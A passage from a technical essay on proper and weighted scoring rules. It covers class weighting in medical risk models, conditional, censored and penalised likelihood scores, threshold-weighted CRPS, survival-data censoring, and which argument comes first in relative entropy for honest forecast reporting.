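Developers of medical prediction models often use outcome weights on purpose. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss on past patients. If only 2% of them had the disease, a model that predicts everybody is healthy is right 98% of the time. To avoid getting such a model, developers may multiply the loss on patients with the disease by a weight, a practice called class weighting. Others resample the data, duplicating patients who had the disease or dropping patients who did not, until the two groups are equal in size. When 2% of patients had the disease, duplicating them until the groups are equal has the same effect as a weight of 49, so the model can be expected to predict 50% for a patient whose risk is 2%.

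Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested four resampling methods on simulated patients. Their 18 scenarios varied the share of patients with the event (50%, 20% or 2%), the number of predictors and the sample size. In each, they trained six types of model with each resampling method and without resampling. In all 18 scenarios, the models trained on the original data were at least as well calibrated, in the frequency sense, as those trained on resampled data, which usually erred by overestimating risk. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, had already found strong overestimation for logistic regression with such corrections, in simulations and in a case study of ovarian cancer.

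Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, did the same with real data from 605,842 patients. They retrained models for ten clinical tasks with event rates from about 2% to 35%. Resampling to equal groups raised the Brier score (here the squared gap for the event alone) by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method, which is about as much as misstating every patient's risk by 17 to 28 percentage points would add. Resampling also didn't help the models tell patients apart. The probability that a model ranks a random patient with the event above a random patient without it fell by no more than about 0.01.

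The theorem explains both findings. Weighting multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which inflates the risks but leaves their order unchanged.

This also shows that class weighting does no harm to a decision if the threshold is adjusted to match. The household from earlier should put out sandbags if the chance of a flood is above 10%. With a weight of 9 on floods and 1 on dry days, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% reports 50%. The household could therefore act on any weighted report above 50% and make the same decisions as it would with honest reports and a threshold of 10%. But the honest report supports those decisions too, and the household's neighbor, who has a different threshold, could also use it directly.

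Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, checked both the direction and size of the distortion. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which showed the disease. With equal weights, the predictions matched the observed frequencies. With weights of 0.99 for pneumonia and 0.01 for its absence, close to those in a well-known earlier version of the task, the theorem implies that the network should predict 50% when the risk is 1% and 84% when it is 5%. The network's predictions closely followed the theoretical curve at these weights and at milder weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Caplin and colleagues judged the fit from graphs. They also proved that the curve is the same for every differentiable, strictly proper loss for two outcomes.

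In the working paper *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested one possible defense of weighted training, that it makes the model concentrate on what matters. Using the pneumonia task and weights of 99 to 1, they trained one network on the weighted loss and another on the ordinary loss, then reweighted the second network's predictions. The second network did better on the weighted loss in every run and at every stage of training, even though that measure should have favored the first. They found the same advantage in a task of recognizing objects in photographs.

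Their explanation is that a loss function influences what a model learns as well as the probabilities it outputs. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, a small improvement in separating risks near 50% lowers the expected logarithmic loss by only about a twenty-fifth as much, while the benefit near 1% is unchanged. Training therefore puts less emphasis on separating the intermediate cases. This is plausible, but weighted training may also do worse because the model effectively learns from a smaller sample when a few patients carry most of the weight. Two tasks are not enough to show that weighted training is always worse.

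### Dividing the weights out again

A supporter of weights can reply that no information is lost if everyone knows the weights. The reader divides each reported probability by its weight and rescales the results to sum to one. For the flood report, dividing 0.278, 0.167 and 0.556 by 1, 1 and 5 gives 0.278, 0.167 and 0.111, and rescaling recovers the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

This reply is correct but incomplete. When Caplin and colleagues divided the odds in their weighted pneumonia predictions by the ratio of the weights, the results agreed well with the observed frequencies. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a similar correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. If Bob knows the weights, he can correct even Alice's misleading bell curve this way. Dividing out the weights moves the center from 2.0 back to 0.99, almost exactly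 on the important peak.

The method fails if any weight is zero. With weights of 0, 1 and 1, the forecaster reports 0, 0.6 and 0.4. A reader can tell that she thinks a minor flood is 1.5 times as likely as a major one, but not whether she expects any flood. If only major floods have a nonzero weight, every forecaster who thinks a major flood is possible makes the same report, so readers learn nothing from it.

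The reader also has to know the weights and be sure that the forecaster has responded to them. A report of 56% for a major flood means 20% if the weight was 5, but 38% if it was 2 and 11% if it was 10. If the forecaster ignored the weights and honestly reported 20%, a reader who divides the odds by 5 will conclude that the risk is under 5%. This is a serious drawback for public forecasts, since most people will read the reported number as the actual probability.

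Rounding can destroy the information too. Suppose a hospital uses weights of 99 to 1 and publishes the inflated risks as whole percentages. All true risks between about 40% and 67% then appear as 99%, and nobody can tell them apart from the published figures. Similar losses occur whenever a forecaster or a model can give only certain reports, because the weights affect which one it gives. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration could not always repair models trained on resampled data. One likely reason is that some of their methods discard most of the healthy patients or create artificial patients with the disease, rather than only reweighting the real ones.

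Dividing out the weights also doesn't make it fair to compare forecasters on the weighted score. The reader can correct the exaggerator's report, but the exaggerator still scores better than the honest forecaster. The comparison is fair only if all the forecasters have adjusted their reports to the same weights, and the growth and inflation models, for example, had not. A grader could reweight every honest report before scoring it, but she would then be using a repaired score instead of the original weighted one.

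## Weightings that keep the honest report best

A river authority that wants forecasters to take the most care over major floods can still get honest reports if its score penalizes them enough for overstating the danger when no major flood comes. Several scores do this, but they differ in how they penalize overstatement and in which errors they leave unpenalized when some of the weights are zero.

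### Reweighting the report before scoring it

Under an outcome-weighted score, a forecaster does best to report her reweighted belief. The authority can save her the trouble by reweighting the report itself. It multiplies each reported probability by the outcome's weight, divides by the sum Σwq, and applies the weighted logarithmic score to the result:

loss = −w(y) ln( w(y) q(y) / Σwq )

The expected loss is now lowest when the reweighted report equals the reweighted belief. If all the weights are positive, only the honest report achieves this, so the score is strictly proper.

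In the flood example, with weights of 1, 1 and 5, the authority reweights an honest forecaster's report to 0.278, 0.167 and 0.556 before grading it, and her expected loss is 1.766. If she reports the reweighted numbers herself, the authority reweights them again, to 0.086, 0.052 and 0.862, and her expected loss rises to 2.262.

Write r for the reweighted belief and a for the reweighted report. The expected extra loss from reporting q, divided by the average weight Σwp, is

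relative attention entropy = Σ r ln(r/a)

Enßlin and colleagues proposed this measure as a replacement for weighted relative entropy. Multiplying it out shows what the repair adds:

relative attention entropy = (weighted relative entropy)/Σwp + ln(Σwq/Σwp)

The last term grows as the forecaster moves probability towards the important outcomes. For the exaggerated report, the first term is −0.306 and the second is 0.582, so the total is 0.276.

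Reweighting is the same operation as updating a belief by Bayes' theorem, with the weights in place of the likelihood. Relative attention entropy is therefore the ordinary relative entropy between belief and report after updating both on the same evidence. In the example, that evidence would be five times as probable with a major flood coming as without one.

Statisticians already had the score behind this measure. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, attribute it to Cees Diks and colleagues, who introduced it in 2011 as the conditional likelihood score:

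loss = −w(y) ln q(y) + w(y) ln Σwq

The two versions differ only by −w(y) ln w(y), which does not depend on the report. Holzmann and Klar show that the same construction works for any proper scoring rule. It applies the rule to the reweighted report, then multiplies the loss by w(y).

Enßlin and colleagues derive relative attention entropy differently, by repeating their derivation of relative entropy but letting the loss depend on the reweighted probability of what happened. This derivation has the same gap as their earlier uniqueness claim, so their requirements do not uniquely determine the measure. The measure's propriety does not depend on the derivation.

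For a yes-or-no event, the conditional likelihood score is the logarithmic score with decision thresholds reweighted. If floods have weight 5 and dry days weight 1, differentiating the expected loss of an honest report twice shows that the weight on a threshold c is 5/(1 + 4c) times its weight in the ordinary logarithmic score. This factor falls from 5 for people who act on the slightest risk to 1 for those who act only when a flood is nearly certain. The authority therefore gets roughly what it wanted, since people who fear missing a flood more than a false alarm have low thresholds.

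### What the conditional score misses when weights are zero

Suppose the authority cares only about floods and sets the weights to 0, 1 and 1. Reweighting turns the honest report of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0, 0.6 and 0.4. It leaves a report of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 unchanged, although that report gives a flood a probability of 1. A report of 0.98, 0.012 and 0.008, which gives a flood a probability of only 0.02, also becomes 0, 0.6 and 0.4. All three reports therefore get the same score every day, because the score depends only on how the forecaster divides the probability of a flood between minor and major.

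Holzmann and Klar call such a score proportionally locally proper, meaning that a report scores as well as the truth exactly when it is proportional to the truth wherever the weight is positive. They find it remarkable that the score is insensitive to errors in the total probability of the region of interest, since computing the score requires that total. If only major floods have a positive weight, every report that gives them some probability has zero loss every day.

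A report that gives the whole region zero probability cannot be reweighted. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023), a paper on software for computing weighted scores, therefore recommends this type of score only when all weights are positive or the events of interest are not rare.

A small positive weight restores strict propriety but gives little incentive to report honestly. With weights of 0.01, 1 and 1, a forecaster who reports 0.1, 0.54 and 0.36 puts the chance of a flood at 90% instead of her honest 50%. She loses an expected 0.007 per day by doing so, compared with 0.511 under the ordinary logarithmic score.

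The conditional score still suits some purposes. An engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall may want to know who best predicts how severe floods will be, regardless of who best predicts when they will come. An authority that issues warnings needs a score that also tests the forecast probability of a flood.

### Adding a penalty or merging the unimportant outcomes

A simple way to test that probability is to charge the forecaster every day for the average weight under her report:

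loss = −w(y) ln q(y) + Σwq

Holzmann and Klar credit this penalised likelihood score to a 2014 paper by Pelenis, whose version also subtracts w(y), which does not change the best report. The score is proper because w p ln(p/q) ≥ w(p − q) for each outcome and the penalty adds Σwq − Σwp to the expected extra loss. The inequality alone does not guarantee that weighted relative entropy is nonnegative, but with the penalty added, each outcome contributes at least zero, and exactly zero only if p = q or the weight is zero. In the flood example, the exaggerated report gains 0.551 on the weighted logarithmic part, but its daily penalty rises from 1.8 to 3.222, so it does worse by 0.871.

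Diks and colleagues also proposed a censored likelihood score. With weights of 0 and 1, it treats outcomes inside the region of interest separately and merges all others into one. The forecaster's loss is −ln q(y) if the outcome y falls inside the region, and otherwise minus the logarithm of the total probability she gave to outcomes outside it.

For weights between 0 and 1, the formula is

loss = −w(y) ln q(y) − (1 − w(y)) ln(1 − Σwq)

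To see why the censored score is proper, suppose the authority announces outcome y with probability w(y) and otherwise says only that it will not reveal the outcome. The censored score is then the ordinary logarithmic loss for forecasting the announcement, averaged over what the authority might announce, up to a term that does not depend on the report. Honesty is therefore optimal for the same reason as before.

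Holzmann and Klar show that each of these scores is the conditional score plus a strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event with reported probability Σwq. Adding the logarithmic score for that event gives the censored score, and adding a less demanding one gives the penalised score. Any other strictly proper score for the event would also work. The less demanding score approximates the logarithmic one when the probabilities are very small, so the censored and penalised scores differ little for rare events. If a region has a 5% chance and a forecaster gives it 10%, with the right proportions inside it, her expected extra loss is 0.015 under the penalised score and 0.017 under the censored one.

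The table gives the expected extra loss compared with honest reporting for weights of 1, 1 and 5. The censored score requires weights of at most 1, so its column uses weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 1 and multiplies the result by 5.

| Report (no flood, minor, major) | Outcome-weighted logarithmic | Conditional | Penalised | Censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.194 | 0.247 | 0.270 |
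| one third each | −0.340 | 0.127 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| 0.278, 0.167, 0.556 | −0.551 | 0.497 | 0.871 | 1.329 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | −0.252 | 1.273 | 2.148 | 4.184 |

The repaired scores penalize every false report, but they penalize understating the danger less than the improper score does. The penalty for the first report falls from 0.647 under the improper score to at most 0.270 under the repaired scores, still two to three times the penalty of 0.092 under the ordinary logarithmic score.

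Censoring can also reveal errors much faster than conditioning. Suppose the weights are 0, 1 and 1, and an honest forecaster whose beliefs are correct competes with a rival who reports 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 every day. The rival badly understates the chance of a flood but gets the ratio of minor to major floods only slightly wrong. The honest forecaster's lead typically takes about 88 days to become significant at the 5% level under the censored score, and about 1,600 days under the conditional one. The lead takes about as long to become significant under the penalised score as under the censored one.

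### Do proper weighted scores help to compare forecasts?

Lerch and colleagues doubted that weighted scores, even proper ones, are much use for comparing forecasts. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test uses the ordinary logarithmic score. In their simulations with two wrong forecasts, weighting brought no systematic improvement.

Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations could not have shown the benefit. The weights emphasised high values, and all the competing forecasts were correct for low values, so there were no irrelevant errors to ignore. They prove that the optimal test for deciding only which of two forecasts is right inside a region, including the region's total probability, uses the difference between their censored scores.

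Suppose the true probabilities are 0.3 for a dry day, 0.2 for rain without a flood, 0.3 for a minor flood and 0.2 for a major one. One forecaster reports 0.48, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.2, so she is right about floods but badly wrong about how likely dry days are compared with rain without a flood. Another reports 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, so her only mistake is about the severity of floods. The second forecaster does better under the ordinary logarithmic score, with an expected extra loss of 0.052 against 0.320. If the authority merges the two outcomes without a flood, the first forecaster has no extra loss and the second still has 0.052.

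Each side is right about a different question. Someone looking for the true model of the river should use all the data, since a model that fails on rainy days is false. An authority that uses the forecasts only to prepare for floods has good reason to choose the first forecaster.

### Why the logarithmic repairs are not local

The conditional, penalised and censored scores all use Σwq, which depends partly on the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur. For example, the reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) both give a minor flood a 30% chance. With weights of 1, 1 and 5, their conditional losses after a minor flood are 1.792 and 2.303, because the second report put more probability on a major flood.

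No other formula could avoid this, because a local proper score for three or more outcomes must use the same multiplier for every outcome. Enßlin and colleagues note that the score behind weighted relative entropy is local and the one behind relative attention entropy is not. Keeping the first score local makes it improper.

With 0-or-1 weights, the censored score is an ordinary logarithmic score on the merged outcomes. It therefore keeps part of the appeal of locality, because the difference between two forecasters' losses still matches the Bayesian evidence available to someone who sees only those outcomes.

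For continuous quantities, a weighted score can be local in a looser sense. Holzmann and Klar apply their reweighting to the Hyvärinen score, which depends on the density's slope and curvature at the observed value. The sum Σwq, here an integral, cancels, so the resulting score is also insensitive to the total probability of the region of interest. In one dimension, this score is, up to a factor of two, the loss that Shetty and colleagues later used for score matching.

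### The two-peaked belief

A proper measure guarantees only that Alice would send Bob her whole belief if she could. In the two-peaked example of Enßlin and colleagues, she can send only one bell curve. Her belief again has equal peaks at −1 and 1, each with a variance of 0.25, but the weights are now milder, proportional to e²ˢ.

Multiplying a bell curve by e²ˢ moves its centre up by twice its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. Alice's reweighted belief therefore has peaks at −0.5 and 1.5. The upper peak holds 98.2% of the probability, so the belief's overall mean is 1.464 and its variance is 0.321.

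If Alice minimises weighted relative entropy, she sends a bell curve with this mean and variance. If she instead minimises relative attention entropy, she sends the bell curve that would have this mean and variance after reweighting. That curve also has a variance of 0.321, but its mean is lower by twice the variance, at 0.823.

| | Mean | Variance | Chance that s is below 0 | Chance that s is above 1.5 |
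|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's belief | 0 | 1.25 | 50% | 8% |
| Curve from ordinary relative entropy | 0 | 1.25 | 50% | 9% |
| Curve from relative attention entropy | 0.823 | 0.321 | 7% | 12% |
| Curve from weighted relative entropy | 1.464 | 0.321 | 0.5% | 47% |

Enßlin and colleagues give a variance of 1.25 for the last curve in the January 2024 version of their paper because they mistakenly dropped a factor of two when minimising over the variance. Redoing the calculation gives 0.321.

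Relative attention entropy puts the curve near the important peak and gives Bob a reasonable idea of the chance of very high values. But he now thinks that s has only a 7% chance of being negative, while Alice thinks the chance is 50%. The steeper the weights, the closer the message comes to describing only the upper peak. This suits Bob if low values don't matter to him, but anyone else who read the message as Alice's overall view would be badly misled, even though the measure behind it is proper.

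### Weighting questions instead of outcomes

Honest reporting remains best if the weights are fixed before the forecaster reports. The authority may count a river that runs through a city five times as much as one that runs through fields, or winter five times as much as summer. On each occasion, the weight multiplies the whole loss by a constant, so it does not change which report is best for her.

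The weight must not depend on the report either. If the authority multiplied each day's Brier loss by the reported chance of a flood, a forecaster could avoid all losses by always reporting zero.

The same idea works within a single forecast. A report on three outcomes answers three yes-or-no questions: will there be no flood, will there be a minor flood, and will there be a major flood? The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the answers, and the authority can weight each one:

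loss = Σ w(s) × (q(s) − 1 if s occurred, or q(s) − 0 if it did not)²

Each square is a proper score for its own question, so the weighted sum is proper as well. The expected extra loss from a false report is

Σ w(p − q)²

With component weights of 1, 1 and 5, the exaggerated report of 0.278, 0.167 and 0.556 has an expected loss 0.699 higher than the honest report's. When the authority multiplied the whole Brier score by the weight of the outcome that occurred, the exaggerated report's expected loss was 0.348 lower than the honest report's. The difference comes from days without a major flood, when component weights still count errors about major floods heavily but outcome weights do not.

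Zero weights cause fewer problems here than in the conditional score. The score remains strictly proper if one component has zero weight, because the other probabilities determine that component's probability. If only major floods have a positive weight, the score still measures the accuracy of their forecast probability, but it does not depend on how the forecaster divides the remaining probability.

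Component weights cannot emphasise one answer to a yes-or-no question. If the only outcomes are flood and no flood, the two squared errors are always equal, so the weights only rescale the score. The authority would have to weight decision thresholds instead.

For a numerical quantity such as a river level, the natural questions are whether the level will be at or below 1 metre, 2 metres and so on. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the squared errors of the answers for every possible level z. The threshold-weighted version multiplies each square by w(z) first:

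loss = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1 if y ≤ z, or F(z) − 0 if y > z)² dz

where F(z) is the reported probability of a level no higher than z. The weight belongs to the level z in the question, so it applies whether or not the river gets that high. This makes the score proper for any non-negative weights. It also removes the advantage of the extremist who always predicts disaster, because on ordinary days he pays for having given high levels too much probability.

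A common weighting is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Allen gives an equivalent method, which replaces every value below the threshold with the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then applies the ordinary score. This is another form of censoring. Holzmann and Klar prove that a report then gets the same expected score as the truth only if it agrees with the truth everywhere above the threshold. The report must also give that region the correct total probability, which the conditional score does not require.

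The score is less selective when the weight covers only a middle range, say from 2 to 3 metres. Moving probability from below 2 metres to above 3 metres changes F(z) throughout the range, so the score still depends on how the forecast splits probability between values below and above it. Pelenis proposed an alternative without this dependence, but its integral is infinite for the common case of a single threshold.

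Another version weights the forecaster's quantiles instead of the levels. For example, the authority might examine only the highest tenth of each forecast distribution. Holzmann and Klar point out that the region it examines then differs from one forecaster to the next. This version is useful for testing whether forecasters describe their own worst cases well, but less useful for comparing what they say about a fixed danger level.

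### The cost of training on weighted scores

If a statistical model can represent the truth and has enough data, training it on any strictly proper score leads to the same forecast. Few models can represent the truth exactly, and for the rest the choice of score determines which errors remain after training. Weights can therefore improve forecasts of extreme events while making forecasts of ordinary ones worse. In an earlier study, Jakob Wessel and colleagues found this trade-off when they trained weather models on weighted scores.

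Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, instead trained models on a mixture:

loss = CRPS + γ × threshold-weighted CRPS

where CRPS is the continuous ranked probability score and γ sets the emphasis on extremes. They chose a mixture because a score that ignores everything below the threshold cannot settle all of a model's parameters. The mixture is itself a threshold-weighted score, with weight 1 below the threshold and 1 + γ above it, so it is strictly proper whenever the ordinary score is.

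They forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second that about 2.5% of observations exceeded. The models were a simple linear model, a neural network that outputs a bell curve cut off at zero, and a neural network that generates samples. They trained each type of network 100 times because random differences in training affect the result.

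The table shows how the mixture with γ = 5 changed performance on later data compared with training on the ordinary score alone. Positive numbers are improvements. Tail calibration measures whether the forecasts correctly predict both the frequency and the severity of winds above the threshold.

| Model | Ordinary score | Threshold-weighted score | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
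| Linear | −0.09% | +0.12% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network, bell curve | −0.11% | +0.28% | +10% | +49% |
| Neural network, samples | −0.15% | +0.43% | +1% | +49% |

The ordinary score gets very slightly worse, while tail miscalibration falls by almost half. The threshold-weighted score improves only very slightly, which suggests that the change matters mainly to users who take the stated probabilities of strong winds at face value. It could matter a lot to them. Many of the networks trained on the ordinary score had nearly identical scores but very different tail calibration, and the mixture reduced this variation.

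Wessel and colleagues also tried adding a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. With the same γ, the penalty improved the linear model's tail calibration by 65%, but worsened its ordinary score by 4.8% and even its threshold-weighted score by 1.2%. The overall calibration error nearly tripled, though from a low starting point. The mixture seems the safer choice, at least for moderately extreme winds, since there were too few observations to test higher thresholds. γ has no natural scale, so users have to find a suitable value by experiment.

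### Scores for events that nobody has observed yet

In medical studies, weights can arise from missing data. Suppose a model forecasts how long patients will live after an operation. Some patients are still alive when the study ends or when they leave it, so researchers know only that they survived to that point. Statisticians call such data right-censored.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) scores survival forecasts by censoring them in the same way as the data. It builds on a general method by de Punder and colleagues, which applies a proper score to the censored forecast and the censored outcome. If every patient is followed for two years, the censored forecast keeps the original probabilities for deaths up to two years and combines all later deaths into one outcome. The logarithmic score then becomes the censored likelihood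 score, and the continuous ranked probability score becomes its threshold-weighted version, with weight 1 up to two years and 0 afterwards.

Patients usually leave a study at different times, and if a patient dies during the study, nobody knows when she would have left. Jonkers and colleagues average the score over the departure times that are consistent with the data. For the ranked probability score, this weights each time in the expected loss by the probability that a patient is still under observation then. The averaged score is proper if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the time of leaving the study is independent of the time of death.

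The probability of leaving has to come from the study or a separate estimate, and must be the same for every forecast under comparison. Some earlier scores need the true distribution of survival times to set their weights. Since nobody knows it, users may substitute the forecast they are grading, which lets each forecast influence its own weights. Jonkers and colleagues tested both approaches in four simulated settings, each with five forecasts, one of which was the truth. Their own scores always ranked the truth first. With weights taken from the forecast, a logarithmic score ranked the truth second in three settings, and a ranked probability score ranked it last in one.

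They also used censored scores to train a model that forecasts two signs of acute kidney injury in intensive care, where observation ends when a patient is discharged or dies. The censored score reduced the joint loss to 30.9, from 43.4 with training that treated the end of observation as the event. This comparison partly favours the new method because it uses the same type of score as the training, but the new model also had slightly lower Brier scores for kidney injury within 6, 12 and 24 hours.

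No such score can test a forecast beyond the period of observation. If a study follows patients for two years, two models that predict very different five-year survival rates can get exactly the same score, as happens with the merged outcomes in the flood example. In a simulation by Jonkers and colleagues with ten kinds of event, the model trained on censored data had a censored loss of 1.338, close to the best possible 1.313. On the complete event times, which are available only in a simulation, its loss was 14.3, while the best possible was 9.5.

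## What an honest reporter should say when the full belief cannot be sent

A forecaster scored by a proper scoring rule should report her full belief, but the reporting format may not allow it. A weather service may allow only a few standard bulletins, or a form may have room for only one average and one margin of error. The best available report can then depend on which proper rule is used, so she needs to know the rule before she chooses.

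Suppose the flood forecaster, who believes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, can issue only a calm bulletin or an alarming one.

| Bulletin (no flood, minor, major) | Relative entropy, belief first | Relative entropy, report first | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 (calm) | 0.437 | 0.191 | 0.058 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 (alarming) | 0.360 | 0.395 | 0.260 |

The reporter should issue the alarming bulletin under the logarithmic score and the calm one under the Brier score. Swapping belief and report in the relative entropy also changes the result, and people do this surprisingly often.

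### Why the belief goes first

Relative entropy with the belief first is Σ p ln(p/q), an average weighted by the forecaster's probabilities. She gives a major flood a 20% chance, so a bulletin that puts it at 1% incurs a large penalty. With the report first, relative entropy is Σ q ln(q/p), an average weighted by the bulletin's probabilities, so that error has a weight of only 1%.

The logarithmic score leads to the first of the two orders, because the forecaster calculates her expected loss from her own belief. Leike and Enßlin wrote their paper largely to settle this point. They found many works that minimised relative entropy in the other order, some without giving a reason. Enßlin (2025), in *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain*, gives the more general rule that the presumably better-informed state of knowledge goes first, because relative entropy averages over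 it.

The order matters most when the belief has several peaks and the report can have only one. In Leike and Enßlin's example, the belief about a quantity s is an equal mixture of two bell curves with variance 1, centred at −3 and 3, and the report must be a single bell curve. If the report has mean m and variance v, its expected logarithmic loss is

½ ln(2πv) + (V + (M − m)²)/(2v)

where M and V are the mean and variance of the belief. This is lowest at m = M. The derivative with respect to v then vanishes at v = V, so the best bell curve has the same mean and variance as the belief. This rule is called moment matching. It holds for a belief of any shape with a finite mean and variance, and *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, a 2018 textbook, proves it for several dimensions too.

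Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the width of each peak and 9 from their distance from the centre. If the report is instead the first argument of the relative entropy, the best curve lies almost exactly on one of the two peaks.

| | Belief | Curve with belief first | Curve with report first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 3 (or −3) |
| Variance | 10 | 10 | about 1 |
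| Chance that s is below 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% (or 99.9%) |
| Chance that s is between −1 and 1 | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| Relative entropy, belief first | 0 | 0.46 | 8.31 |
| Relative entropy, report first | 0 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Neither curve describes the belief well. The broad one puts a quarter of its probability in the gap between the peaks, where the belief has almost none. The narrow one puts almost no probability on outcomes that the forecaster thinks are 50% likely in total.

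### The case for putting the report first

The main argument for the other order is that it is easier to compute. In many scientific problems, the belief comes from combining a complicated model with data, and nobody can directly calculate its mean or variance, which moment matching needs. With the report first, all averages are over a bell curve, which is simple, and the belief's normalising constant drops out of the minimisation. Pinski, Simpson and colleagues (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Approximation for Probability Measures on Infinite Dimensional Spaces*, give this as one reason for choosing the order. Leike and Enßlin accept the argument for as long as the better approximation is too hard to compute.

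Pinski and colleagues also prefer the sharper fit. They consider a broad curve over two peaks undesirable in many situations, whereas a curve fitted with the report first can capture the shape of a single peak. Leike and Enßlin reply that someone who receives the narrow curve may be very confident that s is near 3, although the computation could just as well have ended near −3 from a different starting point. If one bell curve cannot describe the belief, they would rather permit other reports, such as two curves, than change the measure of fit.

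The reply seems right for communication, because a receiver who sees only the narrow curve cannot know that a second peak exists. The sharper fit is easier to defend inside a computation if the user knows about both peaks, or if the peaks are mirror images that describe the same thing.

The report-first order does not reliably pick out a peak either. Pinski and colleagues study a density proportional to exp(−(s² − 1)²/(4ε)), whose peaks at −1 and 1 broaden as ε grows. When ε is small, the best bell curves are centred near the peaks. When ε passes about 0.123, the centre of the best curve jumps from about 0.87 to 0 and stays there, although the belief has hardly changed. Moment matching gives a mean of 0 for every ε.

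Leike and Enßlin answer two further arguments. The first is that minimising the relative entropy with the report as its first argument raises a lower bound, used by some fitting algorithms, on the logarithm of the probability of the data. They reply that those algorithms yield a single most probable value, which answers a different problem. The second comes from a 2008 paper by Tseng and Caticha, who require that simplifying a belief in two steps give the same result as simplifying it in one. Leike and Enßlin reject this requirement by comparing it to rounding: 1.49 rounds directly to 1, but becomes 2 if it is first rounded to 1.5.

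Moment matching often passes the two-step test. If a forecaster replaces her belief with the best bell curve, and then replaces that curve with the best bell curve of variance 4, she ends up with the same curve as if she had gone straight to the second step. This is because a bell curve's expected loss depends on the belief only through the belief's mean and variance, and the first step preserves both.

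### How the receiver updates

Enßlin and colleagues also specify how a message from their sender, Alice, changes Bob's belief. Alice picks a quantity f(s) that depends on the situation s and tells Bob her expected value for it. The message is honest if she really expects that value. Bob then uses maximum entropy updating, which changes his prior belief as little as possible to match the message. Of all the beliefs that give f the stated expected value, he adopts the one with the lowest relative entropy from his prior, with the new belief as the first argument. To find it, he multiplies each prior probability by exp(μf(s)), rescales the results to sum to one, and chooses μ to give the stated expected value.

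Alice and Bob thus minimise the same function over different arguments. Alice holds her belief fixed as the first argument and varies the second, while Bob holds his prior fixed as the second argument and varies the first. Leike and Enßlin suspect that this caused the confusion about the order of the arguments.

Enßlin and colleagues show how ordinary speech fits the format with the sentence "Tomorrow's weather should be alright". They let s be −1 for bad weather, 0 for alright and 1 for good. They take "alright" to mean that the expected value of s is 0, and "should" to express how sure the speaker is, which they translate as a variance of 1/4.

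Since the expected value is 0, good and bad weather must be equally probable. The variance, 1/4, is then the sum of their probabilities, so Bob assigns 1/8 to bad, 3/4 to alright and 1/8 to good. If Alice had said "might" instead of "should", which they translate as a variance of 1/2, he would have assigned 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

The variances are a convention, as Enßlin and colleagues note, so speaker and listener must agree on them. If Bob starts with equal probabilities, and Alice means a variance of 1/4 but he assumes 1/2, he loses 0.131 of the 0.363 nits she could have given him.

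Their calculation starts from equal probabilities, but any prior that allows all three kinds of weather gives the same answer. The two statements and the requirement that probabilities sum to one already determine the three probabilities, so maximum entropy updating can return only one distribution.

The receiver's prior matters when the message doesn't determine the full belief. Suppose no flood, a minor flood and a major flood have severities 0, 1 and 2. Alice gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but tells Bob only that the expected severity is 0.7. If Bob started from equal probabilities, he moves to 0.495, 0.310 and 0.195, which is nearly her belief. If he instead thought floods unlikely and started from 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, he ends up with 0.542, 0.216 and 0.242. To get there, he multiplies the probability of a minor flood by 4.48 and that of a major one by 4.48², then rescales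 all three to sum to 1.

Of all the beliefs Bob can reach by varying μ, the one that matches Alice's expected value for her chosen quantity is the closest to her belief, measured by relative entropy with her belief as the first argument. *GLASS* (2017), a paper on approximating probability distributions in data analysis, makes the same connection between maximum entropy and moment matching. If Alice sends a mean and a variance, and Bob has no prior preference for any value, he arrives at the Gaussian with that mean and variance.

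Enßlin measures Bob's progress by how much closer he has come to Alice's belief. In the flood example, the relative entropy from her belief to his falls from 0.563 to 0.020 nits, so he has gained 0.543 nits, or 96% of what she could have told him. This gain can differ from the change Bob notices, which is the relative entropy between his new belief and his old one. If Alice knows a coin shows heads but convinces an undecided Bob that it shows tails, he seems to have gained one bit, although he is now worse informed. If she is honest and he updates by maximum entropy, the two measures are equal.

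Alice can also send her whole belief in this format, by stating the probability of each outcome. Enßlin and colleagues show that a single expected value is enough if she knows Bob's prior. She then sends the expected logarithm of the ratio of her probability to his, which is the relative entropy. This saves little in practice, because she also has to tell him the value of that logarithm for every outcome.

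### When the sender knows what the receiver needs

Relative entropy measures how much of Alice's belief Bob is missing, but not whether he needs the missing part. Enßlin and colleagues therefore consider a case where Bob has to act on what Alice tells him, and Alice wants what is best for him by his own standards.

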